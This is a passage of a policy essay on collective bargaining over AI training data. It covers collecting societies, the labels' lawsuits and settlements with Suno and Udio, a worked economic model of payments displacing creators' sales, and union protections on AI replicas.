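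Making everyone sell through one body would bring in the large catalogues but leave buyers with a single seller. Reddy fears that India's single mandatory collective would set prices without competition, and prefers rival cooperatives that owners could choose between. Competition between cooperatives would help small buyers only if one cooperative's works could substitute for another's. Otherwise buyers would have to pay several cooperatives, and any minimum fees would weigh most on the smallest buyers.

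Large owners may also dominate a collecting society, because EU law allows these societies to weight members' votes by the money each member receives. A publisher that had sold its archive to one developer on favourable terms would have a reason to vote against licensing similar works cheaply to that developer's competitors. Keller warns that a levy would reproduce the existing balance of power if all the money passed through copyright-based bodies. To protect start-ups, a society that licensed AI training would need rules on access, equal treatment and prices like those in the ASCAP decree.

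## What would be built differently, and who would be paid

Data contributors might change what AI companies build even if they barely slowed them down. The nearest test is AI music. Some of the record labels that sued Suno and Udio, American start-ups whose software turns a written request into a finished song, have since won changes to both products. Labels have more leverage than most data contributors because generated songs compete directly with their recordings, so these changes are probably near the most that contributors could win.

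### What the labels won from Suno and Udio

Universal, Sony and Warner sued both companies in June 2024 for training on their recordings without permission. They sued together but have settled separately.

| Label | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Still suing | Settled, October 2025 |
| Warner | Settled, November 2025 | Settled, November 2025 |
| Sony | Still suing | Still suing |

Universal Music Group (2025) announced its settlement with Udio and licences for both recordings and songs. Warner's deal with Udio also covers both, according to Bloomberg Government's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025). Sony filed another suit against Udio in July 2026 (Moon, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*, 2026). In December a judge ordered Udio to give Sony a sample of its prompt and output logs (order quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Udio Must Give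 Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs*, 2026).

Universal and Sony filed a second suit against Suno in September 2026, over 60,202 more recordings (PayAuthors, *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno*, 2026). At the legal maximum of $150,000 per work, damages would be about $9 billion. A court is unlikely to award that much, but claims on this scale help explain why a start-up would agree to change its product.

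The most striking change is to the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, reports that Suno promised in its settlement with Warner to launch licensed models and retire the old ones. Suno did both on 9 September 2026. By contrast, Anthropic's settlement with authors required it to destroy its pirated files but let it keep its models.

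Suno trained the new model, v6, from scratch on data licensed from Warner, BMG and the distributor Believe, and on its users' preferences, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). The software makes two versions of each song and records which one the user prefers. Suno says v6 contains no data from Universal or Sony. Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026) reports that the two labels allege Suno trained it indirectly on unlicensed music. Outsiders can't easily check either claim, because Suno hasn't said which catalogues it used or how much music they contained.

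Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, told reporters that the partnerships were a way to build new products with the music industry, not to acquire training data. If he is right, Warner's leverage came more from its lawsuit and its artists than from any shortage of recordings to train on. Suno's release of a model without two of the three major catalogues also suggests this, unless the labels can prove their allegation.

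The deals also restrict what users can do with the songs they generate. Udio's chief executive said users of its new service wouldn't be able to download what they make, Newsday reported. Suno still allows downloads but limits how many songs a subscriber can download each month. These limits help keep generated songs off the streaming services, where they would compete with the labels' artists. But Suno's deal with Believe makes some Suno users' songs eligible for distribution to those services.

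Artists get some control over their voices. Udio's users will be able to remix licensed songs and replace the singer with a Universal artist who has opted in, according to Briefly's *Universal Music Group and AI Music Company Udio Reach Agreement in Lawsuit*. Believe's artists can choose whether to take part in Suno's new products. But the singer Jason Isbell and three other artists sued Suno in September 2026, alleging that it exploited their names and likenesses without consent.

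These changes came with little visible delay. About ten months passed between Suno's settlement with Warner and the launch of v6, and Suno might have needed much of that time to train a new model anyway. The company says v6 makes better music than earlier versions. AI music kept advancing, although Suno's users lost some freedom to download songs and Udio's users lost all of it.

AI music therefore supports the view that bargaining redirects AI more than it slows it, but it is a limited guide to frontier models. Large labels won these terms by acting separately, while collecting societies have mostly gone to court. Germany's GEMA won a case against Suno in Munich in July 2026, and the Danish and Canadian societies have their own suits. Suno also sold only music, whereas a frontier developer facing the same demands could drop its music feature and lose very little.

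### When payment costs creators their customers

Payment can also change how a platform treats human work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform, such as a stock-photo site, that sells creators' work alongside the output of an AI trained on it. The platform sets one price for all human work and another for AI output.

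This example uses the values behind one of their charts, converted into dollars and scaled to 1,000 buyers. The platform has two photographers. The stronger one's picture is worth $70 to a buyer whose taste it fits exactly, and the weaker one's is worth $40. Buyers' tastes are spread evenly between the two styles, and a picture's value to a buyer falls by up to $100 as the match gets worse. The AI can match any taste, and its pictures are worth $55 to every buyer, the average of the two photographers' quality.

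Photographers receive 30% of the revenue from their own sales. The weaker photographer needs to earn $516 to cover the cost of staying on the platform, and the stronger one needs $902. A photographer who leaves takes their training data with them.

The platform needs both photographers. If either left, the AI would get worse, and users would struggle to steer it away from the other's style. The platform could then sell the remaining photographer's pictures or AI output, but not both. It would make at most about $8,600, less than the $10,600 it made before it had AI.

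Suppose first that the platform doesn't pay for training data. It keeps all the revenue from AI output, so it raises the price of human work to encourage buyers to switch to AI. But if the weaker photographer sells too little, they will leave. The platform therefore stops at a price of $35.10, where the weaker photographer sells 49 pictures and earns the $516 they need to stay.

Now suppose the platform has to share 30% of its AI revenue equally between photographers who allow training. The weaker photographer receives about $7,600 without selling any pictures. Since the platform no longer needs to protect those sales, it raises the price of human work to $62.50, which nobody will pay for a picture worth at most $40. Both photographers still allow training, because refusing would cost them their share of the AI revenue without bringing back any customers.

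| | Before AI | AI, no payment for data | AI, with payment for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of human work | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of AI output | | $55 | $55 |
| Weaker photographer's sales | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger photographer's sales | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI sales | | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker photographer's income after costs | $500 | $0 | $7,100 |
| Stronger photographer's income after costs | $2,600 | $2,800 | $8,100 |
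| Platform's profit | $10,600 | $42,900 | $38,900 |
| Buyers' gain | $9,800 | $6,200 | $300 |
| Total surplus | $23,500 | $51,900 | $54,400 |

The AI is equally good and equally expensive with or without payment, so the extra loss of sales comes entirely from the higher price of human work. Total surplus rises by about 5% because more buyers get a picture that fits their taste. But buyers lose almost everything they had gained, because the platform charges them exactly what AI output is worth to them.

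The gap widens as the AI improves. Without payment, the photographers' sales stay the same, because the platform still has to keep both of them. With payment, the stronger photographer loses customers too, and once AI output is worth $70, nobody buys human work and each photographer earns $10,500 from AI revenue alone.

In this example the platform makes more money by not paying, so photographers would need a law or a strong union to win payment. If photographers' costs were higher, the platform would have to give up more AI sales to keep them, and paying them could be more profitable.

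Luo and colleagues also tested other ways of dividing the money. If each photographer's share depended on how much their work improved the AI, about $2,100 would move from the weaker photographer to the stronger one, but the weaker one would still have no customers. In this example, customers return only if the effort of writing prompts costs a buyer more than about $36.

The 30% share is far higher than any levy proposed for frontier developers, but the result doesn't depend on a share that high. At the prices in the right-hand column, a share of just over 2% would cover the weaker photographer's costs.

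The model fits a photo site much better than a frontier developer. In the model, losing one creator badly damages the AI, whereas a frontier developer can do without any one novelist. The developer has no reason to protect that novelist's sales, whether or not it pays for the work. It also doesn't set the price of novels, so a payment from it would add to the novelist's income without driving readers away. The model also has only one platform, so no rival can offer the photographers' work at a lower price. The originality penalty in Dai and colleagues' model likewise depends on a single company setting prices.

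Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the effect would be weaker if the platform could keep the data of creators who leave. Their model also holds the amount and quality of work fixed, so it can't show whether photographers with no customers would keep taking good pictures. Still, the model gives creators on such platforms a reason to bargain for more than money. A creator who wants an audience would need limits on the competing product, such as Udio's ban on downloads.

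### Who receives the money

The photographers in the model receive payments directly, but most real contracts pay a publisher, a label or a platform. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list 24 major deals, seven of which pay the original creators. One of the seven is with Mercor, which pays people for new work, and the others are two each for text, music and video.

In the two text deals, HarperCollins gives the author half of the $5,000 it receives for each title, and Le Monde's journalists share 25% of an undisclosed sum, so outsiders can't tell which deal pays each person more. Payment for a book is easy to assign because a book usually has one author and its own contract. A newspaper's archive is the work of a whole newsroom, and Le Monde's journalists needed a union to get a share. If News Corp's journalists had received the same 25% of its deal with OpenAI, they would have shared at least $12.5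 million a year.

In music, Suno has paid its partner labels a share of revenue since it launched v6, and the labels decide how much to pass on to artists, according to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026). Constantin reports that artists will earn money from Suno only when it launches further products.

The American Federation of Musicians, the union that struck against recording in 1942, sued Universal and Warner in June 2026 for licensing recordings to two AI companies without compensating the musicians who played on them (Law360, *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*). The union argues that its collective agreement entitles session musicians to payment for "new uses" of their recordings. Universal said it wanted to settle the matter through negotiation, and Warner said it was disappointed (Nyheter24, *Musikjättar stäms över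 AI-pengar*, 2026). Warner has since asked the court to dismiss the case (Mixmag, *Warner Music asks court to throw out musicians' union lawsuit*). If the musicians win, they will get a share of the AI licensing money under an agreement negotiated before AI music existed.

The European Parliament has defended payment for AI training as a matter of creators' fundamental rights. Elena Izyumenko, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, replies in an October 2026 paper that stronger copyright may mainly benefit the companies that have acquired it from creators (summarised in Rijo, 2026, *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*). She cites the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, which protects a person's interests in works "of which he is the author", and a record label doesn't become a song's author by buying it.

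Izyumenko finds a weakness in each of two remedies, a general levy on AI to fund culture and a legal right to a small payment for each creator. Her criticism applies equally to collective bargaining. A society could win a high price and still leave most writers and musicians no better off if its members were mainly companies. Open Future's proposal would partly address this by guaranteeing a minimum for authors and performers.

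### Terms other than money

The protections that writers' and actors' unions have won are mostly against employers replacing or imitating their members. The Writers Guild's 2023 agreement sets rules on credit and pay, and requires studios to disclose when material they give writers was generated by AI.

Actors won more detailed terms the same year. A studio that wants to make a digital replica of a performer has to describe the intended use and get the performer's consent. If it hired the performer for the production, it also has to pay them for the days they would otherwise have worked.

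The actors' union SAG-AFTRA reached an agreement with video game companies in 2025, after a strike of almost a year. It lets performers suspend their consent to the use of their digital replicas during a strike, so a company can't use the replicas to generate new material while the performers refuse to work. Few other contributors can take back something they have already delivered. Performers can because a replica imitates one identifiable person and a company can stop using it.

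These agreements bind studios and game companies. They don't limit which texts a frontier developer may use to train a general-purpose model, or what its customers may do with it.

Licences signed by developers contain limits, but these mostly protect the licensed work itself. HarperCollins caps word-for-word copying, and the academic publisher Wiley licenses its material only for a limited time and for use in a controlled environment. None of the terms that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list would stop a developer from selling its model to an army, for example, or to a company that planned to replace its writers.

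Developers have reason to refuse such terms when accepting them would cost more than the data is worth. Amazon pays the New York Times up to $25 million a year. If the newspaper also barred Amazon from selling AI tools to other newsrooms, and Amazon lost $100 million a year in sales as a result, Amazon would do better without the archive. A limit on copying the newspaper's own articles would cost it far less. Contributors are therefore likely to win control over their own work, voices and likenesses long before they influence what general-purpose models do. Wider limits would probably require a law, or a group of contributors whose data can't be replaced.

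### Where developers would put their effort

There is little direct evidence that licensing leads developers to build specialised models. Developers already pay high prices for specialised data. Tempus, an American health-data company, has a three-year, $200 million deal to supply anonymised patient and genetic records, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. That is about $67 million a year, slightly more than Google pays for Reddit's posts. But hospital records were never on the open web, so developers would have had to buy them even if no contributors had organised.

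Bargaining could still change which data is the better buy. At HarperCollins's price, a 70,000-word book costs about $71 per thousand words. A specialist who earns $80 an hour and writes 500 usable words an hour costs $160 per thousand. If an authors' society more than doubled the book's price, the developer would do better to hire the specialist, who could also write about the subjects the model gets wrong. A successful society of textbook authors might therefore shift some of developers' spending to commissioned data. That money would go to people paid by the hour, and some of it would not reach the society's members.

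Collective licences could help under-represented languages, because one society may represent most of the professional writers in a small country. The Dutch model GPT-NL is the best example so far, but it is a national project. A frontier developer would first compare the price of a licence with its sales in that language.

Suppose that a collecting society asks €5 million a year for all the books in its language, and the developer earns only €2 million a year from people who speak it. The developer will refuse and use whatever text it can find on the web, so its model will be worse in that language. A 3% share of that revenue would cost the developer €60,000 a year and keep the books in the training data, but it would pay the authors very little.

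Bargaining alone is therefore unlikely to make frontier developers invest in small languages. A levy that reserves money for libraries, public broadcasters and public AI projects could do more because it could fund text in a language that few customers use.
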